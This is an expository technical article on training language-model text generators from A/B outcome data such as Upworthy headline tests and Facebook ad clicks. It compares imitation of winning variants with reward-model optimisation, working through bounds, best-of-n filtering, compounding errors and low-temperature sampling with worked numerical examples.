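# Training a generator on outcome data: imitating the winners or optimising a learned reward

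## Outcome data and the two ways to train on them

Organisations that publish text often try several versions of it on real readers and record the results, such as clicks on a headline, sales from a product page or shifts of opinion after a message. A laboratory can use these records in two main ways to train a language model to write better versions. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce the versions that won. Reward optimisation first trains a separate model on both winning and losing versions to predict how well any text would do, then adjusts the writing model until it produces texts that the first model predicts will do well. The two methods can produce quite different models from the same records.

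### A headline test

The US media publisher Upworthy ran a randomised test for every article it published between January 2013 and April 2015. Writers and editors drafted several "packages" for each article, each consisting of a headline, an image and sometimes a line of text. Whenever a browser requested a page, the site's software picked one package at random and placed it there as a preview. A view means that the site sent the preview to a browser; some previews sat at the bottom of the page, where many readers never scrolled. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by views. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) publicly released the records in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which covers 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages, with about 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks.

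Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, a study of headline testing, reproduce the counts for an article about fracking in New York:

| Headline | Clicks | Views | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply | 15 | 2,675 | 0.56% |
| How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes | 19 | 2,639 | 0.72% |
| Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking | 34 | 2,734 | 1.24% |

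The article is the same in all three rows, and each visitor was randomly assigned a headline, so any difference in click rate larger than chance would produce comes from the headline. But chance can produce sizeable differences. The two weaker headlines, with 15 and 19 clicks, are less than one standard error apart, and the Yoko Ono headline leads the runner-up by a little under two standard errors.

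This is typical of the archive. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) searched its later tests for pairs of headlines that had the same image and lead paragraph but significantly different click rates at the 5 per cent level. They found at least one such pair in 2,892 of 4,305 tests, or 67 per cent. That share overstates how many tests contain a real difference, since four headlines make six possible pairs and some will differ significantly by chance. The remaining third of tests still have a headline with the most clicks, but its lead may be due to chance.

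Ye and colleagues report an average CTR of 1.52 per cent across the whole archive. After they excluded tests of images, 17,681 tests with 77,245 headlines remained, and half of those tests compared exactly four headlines.

The archive poses two problems for anyone training on it. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, a caching fault probably kept the site from assigning headlines at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, advise researchers who want causal conclusions to exclude all 7,004 tests from that period, 22 per cent of the archive. The second problem is the "winner" column, which records the package the editors chose to publish after the test. This was sometimes not the one with the highest click rate, so a model trained on the column would learn the editors' preferences as well as the readers'.

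### Vocabulary and a four-output example

A *generator*, or policy, is a model that gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$ for a given prompt $x$. For headlines, the prompt is the article and the outputs are all possible headlines for it. *Variants* are different outputs tried for the same prompt, and *outcome data* record each variant and its measured result. The *winner* of a comparison is the variant with the better result, and the *loser* is the one it beat. In one pair that Jung and An take from the archive, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." won with a CTR of 1.20 per cent. The loser, a question about why no one was calling Batman crazy, had a CTR of 0.27 per cent.

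The *data distribution*, $\mu$, gives the probabilities with which the logging process produced its variants. At Upworthy it reflects the habits of a team of writers, who often wrote teasers and almost never wrote verse. The *demonstrator* is whoever or whatever produced the outputs that a model learns to imitate. If a laboratory trains on every headline in the log, the demonstrator is the team of writers. Training only on the winners makes the demonstrator the team combined with the test that selected among its headlines, which is usually a stronger source than the team alone.

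A small invented case makes the methods easier to compare. One prompt has four possible outputs:

| Output | Logged probability $\mu$ | True CTR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 2% |
| C | 0.2 | 3% |
| D | 0.1 | 4% |

The logged outputs have an average CTR of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.0$ per cent. An output's "true" CTR is its rate over unlimited views, which a test with a few thousand views can only estimate. The example assumes that the best output is also the rarest. Real writers may well favour their better ideas, in which case there is less room for training to raise the average CTR.

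Suppose one test in the log tried A, B and C, with 10,000 views each, and they got 100, 200 and 300 clicks. Imitating the winners keeps only the text of C and discards A, B and all three click counts. A reward model uses all three variants and their click counts. Output D did not appear in this test, but its logged probability is one in ten, so it will appear in others.

### Imitation

The imitation loss is the negative log-probability that the generator gives to the chosen outputs:

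$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim W}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Here $W$ is the set of chosen records, $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. If the generator gives C a probability of 0.2, the loss on the record of C is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the chosen outputs, which reduces the total probability of the others because probabilities sum to one. For a text of many words, the log-probability is a sum over tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process, so the same formula applies to a headline and an essay.

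The measured outcome affects this formula only through the choice of $W$. Unless the trainer adds weights, a headline that won by one click counts as much as one that won by three hundred.

Firms also train generators to imitate texts chosen for reasons other than their outcomes. Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the model behind the tool's early versions learned to imitate rewritten ads. A larger language model wrote many of the rewrites, and contractors wrote some for the second version, under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". Imitating these rewrites is different from imitating ads already shown to attract clicks, so any comparison with reward optimisation needs to treat the two kinds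 of imitation separately.

### The reward model

A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a score to any output, including outputs that nobody has tried. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on ads for which advertisers had submitted several human-written texts while the image, title and target audience stayed the same. They kept texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, each with a text of higher CTR, $y_w$, and one of lower CTR, $y_l$. They then fitted the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

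$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the winner and loser have equal scores, and 0.31 when the winner's score is higher by one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt would not change it. The test of A, B and C yields three pairs: C over B, C over A, and B over A. Output B, which imitation discards, is the loser in one pair and the winner in another.

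Pairwise labels drop the size of the win. Jiang and colleagues tried predicting the CTR of each text directly instead, but found that the resulting model was worse at ordering similar texts, which a generator needs it to do. Jung and An fit a model to the views and clicks of every variant. It predicts the click rate of headline $j$ in test $i$ as $\sigma(\alpha_i + \ell_{ij})$, where $\ell_{ij}$ is the headline's score and $\alpha_i$ absorbs the appeal of the article itself. Without $\alpha_i$, a dull headline on a popular subject would get too high a score.

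### Reward optimisation

With a score in hand, the laboratory can train the generator to maximise it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The most important part of this expression is $y\sim\pi$, which means that $y$ is sampled from the current generator rather than taken from the log, as it is in the imitation loss. Outputs sampled this way are called *on-policy data*. At each step, the generator produces an output, the reward model scores it without any new clicks from readers, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

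The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ agree, and it grows quickly when $\pi$ favours outputs that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would rarely produce. If the logged probabilities in the example are the reference, a generator that gives each of the four outputs a probability of 0.25 has a divergence of 0.12 nats and an average CTR of 2.5 per cent. A generator that always produces D has a divergence of 2.30 nats and an average CTR of 4 per cent.

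The strength $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalises that distance. Let the reward be the true CTR in percentage points. With $\beta = 1$, the generator that always produces D has a penalised reward of $4 - 2.30 = 1.70$, below the even mixture at 2.38 and a generator that never moved at 2.0. With $\beta = 0.5$, its penalised reward is 2.85, and it beats both. A small $\beta$ therefore allows a large move. Whether that move is a good idea depends on how accurate the score is, and this calculation assumes a perfect score.

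The two methods are often used in sequence. Jiang and colleagues used reward optimisation to improve the second version of their imitation model. *Beyond Quality* (2025), a paper on generating sets of ad headlines, uses a KL penalty to keep the generator close to its supervised version.

The approach is also older than the current generation of language models. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) names as a pioneer a 2019 system by Hughes and colleagues that used a model's CTR predictions as its reward. In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a headline generator on a learned score for sensationalism. Maximising that noisy score produced unnatural phrases, so they balanced it against maximum likelihood, the statistical name for the imitation loss.

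### Two claims to test

The usual argument against imitation is that an imitator's expected outcome cannot exceed its source's, however capable the model. On this view, a generator that reproduces the example's log perfectly would get 2.0 per cent, and one that reproduces the log's winners would get the winners' average.

The usual case against reward optimisation is that it leaves its training data: the generator moves to outputs on which nobody ever tested the score. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, give the formal condition at stake. They start from a log of contexts, texts and outcomes that some earlier system $\mu$ produced, and ask when the log can reveal the expected outcome of a new generator $\pi$. One requirement is that, given the context, the choice of text must not depend on how well each text would have done.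 Random assignment takes care of this within a headline test. Another requirement is overlap:

$$\mu(y|x) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi(y|x) > 0$$

Overlap requires that every text the new generator might produce had some chance of appearing in the log. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it only distributes readers among the headlines that somebody wrote. The four-output example satisfies overlap, since all four logged probabilities are above zero. If we add a fifth headline, E, that no one at the firm would ever have written, the reward model will still score it, but the log will contain no record to check that score against. Schweisthal and colleagues regard such gaps as normal for text, where any one system covers only a tiny fraction of what could be written.

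## Why imitation is bounded by its data source

A generator that moves away from its log can produce outputs the log doesn't cover. Imitation pulls the generator toward the log, because the imitation loss is lowest when the generator reproduces the log exactly. It follows in two steps that an imitator cannot beat its source, and we can check both steps in the four-output example.

### The loss is lowest at the data distribution

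Suppose a laboratory trains on every text in the log. For one prompt, the expected imitation loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \mu(y)\log \pi(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y \mu(y)\log\mu(y)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y \mu(y)\log\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)}$$

The entropy measures how varied the logged texts are, and training cannot change it. Since the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\mu$, the loss is lowest when the generator gives every text the same probability as the log does.

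The entropy in the example is 1.28 nats. A generator that gives each output a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, so its divergence from the data is 0.11. A generator that produces D 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent has an average CTR of 3.94 per cent, nearly twice the log's 2.0, but its imitation loss is 4.15 nats. Further imitation training on the log would push its CTR back towards 2.0 per cent, because the loss formula does not include clicks.

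The divergence in the imitation loss runs in the opposite direction to the KL penalty in reward optimisation, so it averages over the outputs in the log rather than those the generator produces. Output A is the worst of the four, but it makes up 40 per cent of the log, so an imitator that never produced it would have an infinite loss.

### From matching texts to matching outcomes

Let $r(y)$ now stand for the true outcome of an output rather than a learned score. A generator's expected outcome is the weighted average $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, which depends only on the probabilities $\pi(y)$ because the outcomes are fixed. If $\pi$ equals $\mu$, both have the same expected outcome, which is 2.0 per cent in the example.

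For a generator that matches only approximately, the difference in outcome depends on how much probability sits on the wrong outputs. If outcomes lie between 0 and $R$, moving a share of probability from one set of outputs to another changes the average by at most that share times $R$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the share to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Together these give

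$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\,\big| \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)}$$

With $R = 4$ percentage points, the even mixture can differ from the log by at most 0.92 points, and it is actually 0.5 points higher. The inequality allows differences in either direction, so an imperfect imitator can do better than its source. But imitation training removes departures from the source whether they bring more clicks or fewer.

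This inequality gives a weak numerical guarantee. Suppose no headline for an article could exceed a CTR of 10 per cent. The divergence over the whole headline would have to be below 0.0002 nats to guarantee that an imitator's average CTR is within 0.1 percentage points of its source's. A laboratory can't check this, because it observes only the total loss and doesn't know the entropy of its writers' headlines. The inequality is more useful for showing that the imitator's average approaches its source's as the match improves than for judging how close a particular model is.

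Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use a version of the bound based on the Hellinger distance, $D_H = \sqrt{\sum_y (\sqrt{\pi(y)}-\sqrt{\mu(y)})^2}$. This distance stays finite, whereas KL divergence becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to a text that occurs in the data. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected outcome is at least the source's minus $D_H$. This version is useful below because its rate of improvement with more data is known.

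### Three ceilings

The claim that an imitator is only as good as its data could mean as good as the average demonstrator, the average winner or the best output in the data. In the example, these are 2.0, 2.54 and 4.0 per cent, where the middle figure assumes that winners come from random pairs. People who disagree about whether a model has beaten its data may just be comparing it with different figures.

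A generator trained to imitate the whole log can do no better than the average demonstrator. Suppose two writers each produced half of the example's log. One writes A 70 per cent of the time and B the rest, for an average CTR of 1.3 per cent. The other writes A, B, C and D 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 2.7 per cent. Their combined output matches the logged probabilities, so a generator that imitates it averages 2.0 per cent, less than the better writer.

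Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove the general case in *Transcendence*, a study of whether generative models can outperform the experts they learn from. They assume that several experts label the same inputs, each equally often, and that the learner has unlimited data and can choose any function. The function with the lowest loss is then an equal mixture of the experts. Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, the mixture's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so at least one expert does as well or better. More capacity would not help, since the learner can already represent any function.

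When the laboratory trains a model only on texts that won, the model can't be expected to exceed the average of those winners. It may well beat the average writer, and even the best one, without contradicting the argument, because its demonstrator is now the writers plus the test that selected their texts.

No way of filtering or weighting a log can do better than the best output in it. A filter can make a rare text common, but it can't add one that nobody wrote. In the example, no filter can raise the CTR above 4.0 per cent or produce the fifth headline, E, however good E might be. A firm whose best headline had a CTR of 4 per cent should expect less from a model trained on its winners, because most of them did worse than that. Some of that 4 per cent was probably luck too, a problem discussed in the later section on losing variants.

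The log contains no headlines for a new article, so "the best output in the data" has to mean the best headline the firm's writers might have produced for it. If they would write that headline once in a million attempts, it is formally the upper limit for imitation, but no realistic filter will find it.

### How much a filter raises the average

Let $w(y)$ be the chance that a filter keeps output $y$ when it appears. After filtering, the share of $y$ in the training data is $\mu(y)\,w(y)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is the average chance of being kept across the log. The expected outcome of the filtered data is therefore $\mathbb{E}[w r]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

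$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[r] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[w r]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} \;=\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, r)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

A filter helps to the extent that it keeps better outputs more often. If an output's chance of being kept is unrelated to its outcome, the covariance between the two is zero and filtering only discards data.

Consider random pairs. The firm draws two outputs from the log's distribution, tests both with unlimited views and keeps the winner, choosing at random if the two are identical. Output A survives only when it meets another A and wins the coin toss, which gives it a chance of 0.2. The others follow in the same way:

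| Output | Share of log | Chance of being kept | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1%) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B (2%) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| C (3%) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| D (4%) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Dividing the covariance, 0.27, by the average chance of being kept, 0.5, gives a gain of 0.54 points, so the winners average 2.54 per cent. One winner in six is still A, the worst output, which won because it happened to be paired with itself.

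A laboratory can also keep every text and weight each one by its outcome. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes both variants for robots, either keeping only the high-reward demonstrations or scaling each action's log-likelihood by how much better than usual the action was. The covariance formula applies to weights as well as filters. If each text counts in proportion to its CTR, $w$ is proportional to $r$ and the gain is the variance of the outcome divided by its mean. In the example, the gain is 1.0/2.0, which lifts the average to 2.5 per cent, almost as much as keeping the winners of pairs. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models from logged outputs, explains why. Imitation weighted by positive rewards has its lowest loss at the reward-weighted version of the data distribution, which is still a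 distribution over the same texts.

The covariance has to be measured across versions of the same text, just as Jung and An's model needs a separate term for the appeal of the article. Suppose a publisher keeps every headline with a CTR above 2 per cent. Every headline for an article on a dull subject may fall below that threshold, and every headline for one on a popular subject may exceed it. The covariance between being kept and being clicked is then large across the whole log, but zero within each article, because either all of its headlines are kept or none are. A generator trained on the kept headlines therefore learns nothing about which headline to prefer for a given article.

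### Best-of-n as a filter

Keeping the winner of a pair is best-of-$n$ with $n = 2$. With $n$ draws per prompt, the average CTR of the kept outputs in the example is $4 - 0.4^n - 0.7^n - 0.9^n$ percent. The three powers are the chances that all $n$ draws are no better than A, B and C respectively, and each such outcome lowers the kept output's CTR by one percentage point.

| n | Average CTR of kept outputs | Texts kept from 10,000 | KL from the log (nats) |
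|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.54% | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3.08% | 2,500 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 3.81% | 625 | 1.68 |
| 64 | 3.999% | 156 | 2.29 |

The average approaches 4.0 per cent but never passes it. Most of the gain comes from the first few draws. Going from one draw to four adds 1.08 points, while going from 16 to 64 adds 0.19.

Researchers usually estimate the distance in the last column with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.17 nats at $n = 64$. The true value in the example can't exceed 2.30, the distance to a generator that always produces D. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a more extreme case, equivalent to two equally likely outputs, where the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats while the formula grows without limit. The formula is more accurate for real text, where any particular response has a tiny probability.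 *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that the distance then comes very close to the formula's value. Each doubling of $n$ beyond the first few adds roughly 0.69 nats, so the best of a thousand responses is only about 5.9 nats from its source.

For a publisher, $n$ is the number of headlines in each test. Half of the Upworthy headline tests compared exactly four, which corresponds to 0.64 nats if the headlines were independent draws. They probably weren't, since writers tend to make the headlines for one article different on purpose. Testing 64 headlines at the fracking test's rate of about 2,700 views each would take about 170,000 views per article, roughly ten times the average for a test in the archive.

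Laboratories with an automatic score that takes little compute can use a larger $n$, and several train models on the results so that they needn't draw $n$ samples for every request. The simplest method, which *BoNBoN* calls SFT-BoN, trains the model to imitate the best of $n$ samples. *BOND* (2024) notes that this minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the data. The same ceiling applies here, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) observes that one round of such training makes the model only as good as best-of-$n$ sampling from the model it started from.

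### Why imitators fall short of the ceiling

All of these figures describe a perfect imitator. A real one learns from a finite sample, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derive how far off it may be. ("Behaviour cloning" is the robotics term for imitation by supervised learning.) Suppose the laboratory chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate generators, one of which matches the source exactly. With $m$ training texts and probability at least $1-\delta$, the generator with the lowest loss satisfies

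$$D_H^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

Filtering therefore involves a trade-off, because a stricter filter raises the ceiling but leaves fewer texts to learn from. With the 10,000 logged texts in the table, a class of a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, training on everything guarantees an average CTR within 0.23 points of the log's 2.0 per cent, or at least 1.77. Keeping the best of 16 leaves 625 texts. The possible shortfall grows to 0.93 points, but the ceiling rises to 3.81, so the guarantee rises to 2.88. Keeping the best of 64 leaves 156 texts and guarantees only 2.14. The trade-off still applies to a real language model, but the best value of $n$ in practice could be quite different, because these are worst-case figures and a real model is nothing like a class of a million candidates.

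The shortfall shrinks faster when the demonstrator varies less. Foster and colleagues show that it falls in proportion to $1/m$ when the demonstrator always responds to a prompt in the same way, and to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in general. A hundred times the data therefore cuts the shortfall to a hundredth in the first case and a tenth in the second. The $1/\sqrt{m}$ term depends on the variance of the outcomes. In the example, keeping the best of 16 cuts that variance from 1.0 to 0.16, which partly makes up for the smaller sample.

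New prompts cause a different kind of shortfall, because the guarantee covers only the average over prompts like those in training. A publisher's log has a handful of headlines for each old article and none for tomorrow's, so the generator must infer from other articles what a winner would look like. A model that memorised 10,000 winning headlines would have a very low training loss but might write poor headlines for new articles. If the news turns to a subject the log barely covers, a good average match to the old winners guarantees almost nothing about headlines on that subject.

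### Errors that compound

Language models generate one token at a time, and each token depends on those already written. During imitation training the earlier tokens come from the demonstrator, but in use they come from the model itself, including any mistakes it has made.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for sequences of actions, using a racing game and *Mario Bros.* as test cases. A learner that copies a good driver sees few examples from the edge of the road, so once it strays there it is likely to make more mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step while the learner is still in situations the demonstrator would reach, and $T$ the number of steps. An early error can spoil nearly all the steps that follow. The possible losses, summed over every step where the first error could occur, grow with $\varepsilon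 T^2$, whereas a learner that always recovered at once would lose about $\varepsilon T$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the imitator never recovers from a mistake. In a sequence of 20 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.2, or 1 per cent of the sequence. With 200 steps it is 19, or 9 per cent, and with 2,000 steps it is about 1,140, or 57 per cent. An imitator that recovered immediately would get 0.1 per cent of its steps wrong at any length.

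Foster and colleagues argue that this picture is too pessimistic for models trained with the log-probability loss. They measure the distance between whole sequences instead of counting errors step by step. If a demonstrator has one fixed response to each prompt, and the imitator's complete text differs from it in one case out of a hundred, the imitator loses at most 1 per cent of $R$, whether the text has 20 tokens or 2,000. The bound on $D_H^2$ above already applies to whole sequences and has no term for their length.

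This result requires the total outcome to stay within a fixed range, as a single click does, and the class of generators to contain the demonstrator. The class must also share parameters across positions, as the transformers behind language models do; with separate parameters for every position, $\log|\Pi|$ and the error both grow with length. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length when payoffs accumulate at every step and the demonstrator's behaviour varies. Letting the learner ask the demonstrator for corrections during training does not remove this worst case.

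Their experiments fit the theory, with a complication in the text experiment. For a simulated walker and an Atari game, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps, and the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same or shrank slightly. They also trained a small language model to close sequences of brackets in the right order by copying another model of the same architecture, and here the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to the task becoming harder, and report that a measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose. This explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a proxy for the quantity in the theorem.

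The requirement that the class contain the demonstrator is the hardest to meet when the demonstrators are people. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it fails, even if some generator in the class is close to the source, training on next-token log-probabilities can return one whose squared Hellinger distance from the source is larger than the closest generator's by a factor that grows with sequence length. They prove that any objective that adds up a loss over tokens has this weakness. An estimator that compares whole sequences avoids it in principle, but requires an impractical amount of computation. Errors can therefore still compound with length in the setting closest to practice, although a worst-case result doesn't establish how severe the problem is for a given model.

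The effect should be modest for a single headline. It has perhaps 20 tokens, the reader sees it only when it is complete, and the outcome is a single click or no click. Limited data and unfamiliar articles are likely to hurt performance more. A long sales or persuasion dialogue has thousands of tokens, and another person replies along the way. If the imitator misreads an objection in its second message, that person may reply with an irritated correction of a kind that rarely occurs in the demonstrator's conversations. The model has little training on how to continue from there, so its next message can make matters worse. Measuring the outcome once at the end keeps $R$ fixed but doesn't teach the model how to recover.

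### What the bound assumes

The ceiling holds under three assumptions, and relaxing them is how an imitator can sometimes beat its demonstrators.

- The generator matches its training distribution exactly. A generator that departs from it may do better or worse, by an amount that the KL inequality limits. The theory of the perfect imitator also gives it unlimited data, which leaves no room for whatever a real model carries over from earlier training or from other prompts.
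- Users sample from the generator at its own probabilities. Many systems instead favour the likeliest outputs, which changes the distribution after training. In the example, always taking the likeliest output of the whole-log imitator would yield A and a CTR of 1 per cent, half the supposed ceiling. Where the likeliest output is also a good one, the same change raises the average.
- The dataset stays fixed. Le Roux and colleagues point out that training on positive examples alone keeps a model near the distribution that produced them, and so limits its progress until the laboratory draws new samples. Once it draws new texts from the trained model and tests those, the source has changed and the ceiling must be worked out again.

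## How an imitator can still beat its demonstrators

An imitator can do better than the people it imitates if any of the three assumptions behind the demonstrator ceiling fails. The assumption that users sample at the learned probabilities is the easiest to break, because breaking it takes no further training.

### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

Most language models have a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which controls how strongly they favour likely outputs:

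$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{\pi(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a sampling temperature of $\tau = 1$, the generator uses the probabilities it learned. At $\tau = 0.5$, it squares them and rescales the results to sum to one. In the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, it always picks the most likely output, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose three people answer a question that has one right answer. Each gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that neither of the others makes. An imitator trained on all three learns to give the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each mistake 20 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature raises its accuracy, as the first row shows. In the second row, all three people make the same mistake.

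| Chance of the right answer | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different mistakes | 40% | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| One shared mistake | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

Each person's most common answer is wrong, so greedy decoding from an imitator of any one of them would always fail. The mixture succeeds because the right answer is the only one that more than one person gives, so in effect it wins a vote among the three. When they share a mistake, that mistake wins instead, and a lower temperature makes the imitator worse than any of them.

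Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at all sufficiently low temperatures beats the best expert if and only if greedy decoding does. Greedy decoding can beat the expert even when there is only one. If that expert picks the best answer some of the time and otherwise chooses at random among all the options, the best answer is still the most likely one, so greedy decoding always picks it. For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly shows that a student can filter out random variation in its teacher's labels, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can do.

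### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They took about a billion games, played from January to October 2023, from the public database of the chess site lichess.org. They trained separate 50-million-parameter transformers on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale, where stronger players have higher ratings. The training data were text strings giving each game's moves and result, without the board or the rules. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

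Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Both were rated higher than the best players in their training data, and the model capped at 1000 exceeded them by about 500 points. This happened only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

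The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. If so, stronger players have more of their weaknesses in common, and a vote can't remove those. In support, they found that players' choices in positions that came up more than 100 times varied less in the datasets with higher caps. This is suggestive, but it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. It may also be that a model of this size, playing without seeing the board, can't get much above 1500 whatever games it learns from.

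Most of the improvement came from a few moves. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent, and by over 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, since a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder that few others would have made.

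The result shows that a model can outperform the average demonstrator, and even the best one. It doesn't show that a model can produce anything better than the best output in the data, because a model can play well by more reliably choosing moves that weak players sometimes choose. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

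### When the likeliest output is a poor one

More recent work on language models gives mixed results for greedy decoding. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) covers models trained on checked solutions to maths and programming problems. Greedy decoding beat sampling at every setting tested, though by modest margins. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, greedy decoding solved 58.2 per cent and sampling 57.3 per cent. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the figures were 57.1 and 52.4 per cent.

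*Scrouting* (2026) found the opposite with a model that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, greedy decoding found the right files 11 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for a single sample at a temperature of 0.9. Greedy decoding usually returned nothing, because returning no answer was often the most likely output. It gave an answer on 21 per cent of tasks, against 72 per cent for sampling, though its answers were somewhat better when it gave them.

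Length is a further obstacle. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose steps are each replaced by noise with probability $\eta$, and a learner whose goal is to match the expert without the noise. It shows that learning from logged outputs alone can require an amount of data proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With a 5 per cent chance of noise, this factor is about 3 for a 20-token headline and about 32,000 for a 200-token message. This is roughly because clean examples become scarce as texts get longer. At that noise level, 36 per cent of 20-token texts contain no error, but only about one in 28,000 texts of 200 tokens.

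This doesn't contradict the bound from Foster and colleagues, which had no term for length, because their learner only had to match its source, including the source's errors. It also doesn't contradict the chess result, because the formula describes the worst case. Chess players keep making sensible moves after a blunder, so a model can learn from them how to continue after one.

Sriraman and colleagues also trained a small model to add 31 numbers step by step from an expert with a 20 per cent chance of error at each token. After the expert's first error, everything that followed was noise. Ordinary imitation learned nothing useful even after more than a million examples. A method in which the student wrote and the noisy expert gave its own next token at each point reached perfect accuracy. A laboratory can do this cheaply when the expert is another model, but headline writers would have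 to continue the model's drafts one word at a time. When the form of the noise is unknown, it may also be impossible to distinguish from the expert's intentions, and a log of headlines doesn't show which of a writer's habits are mistakes.

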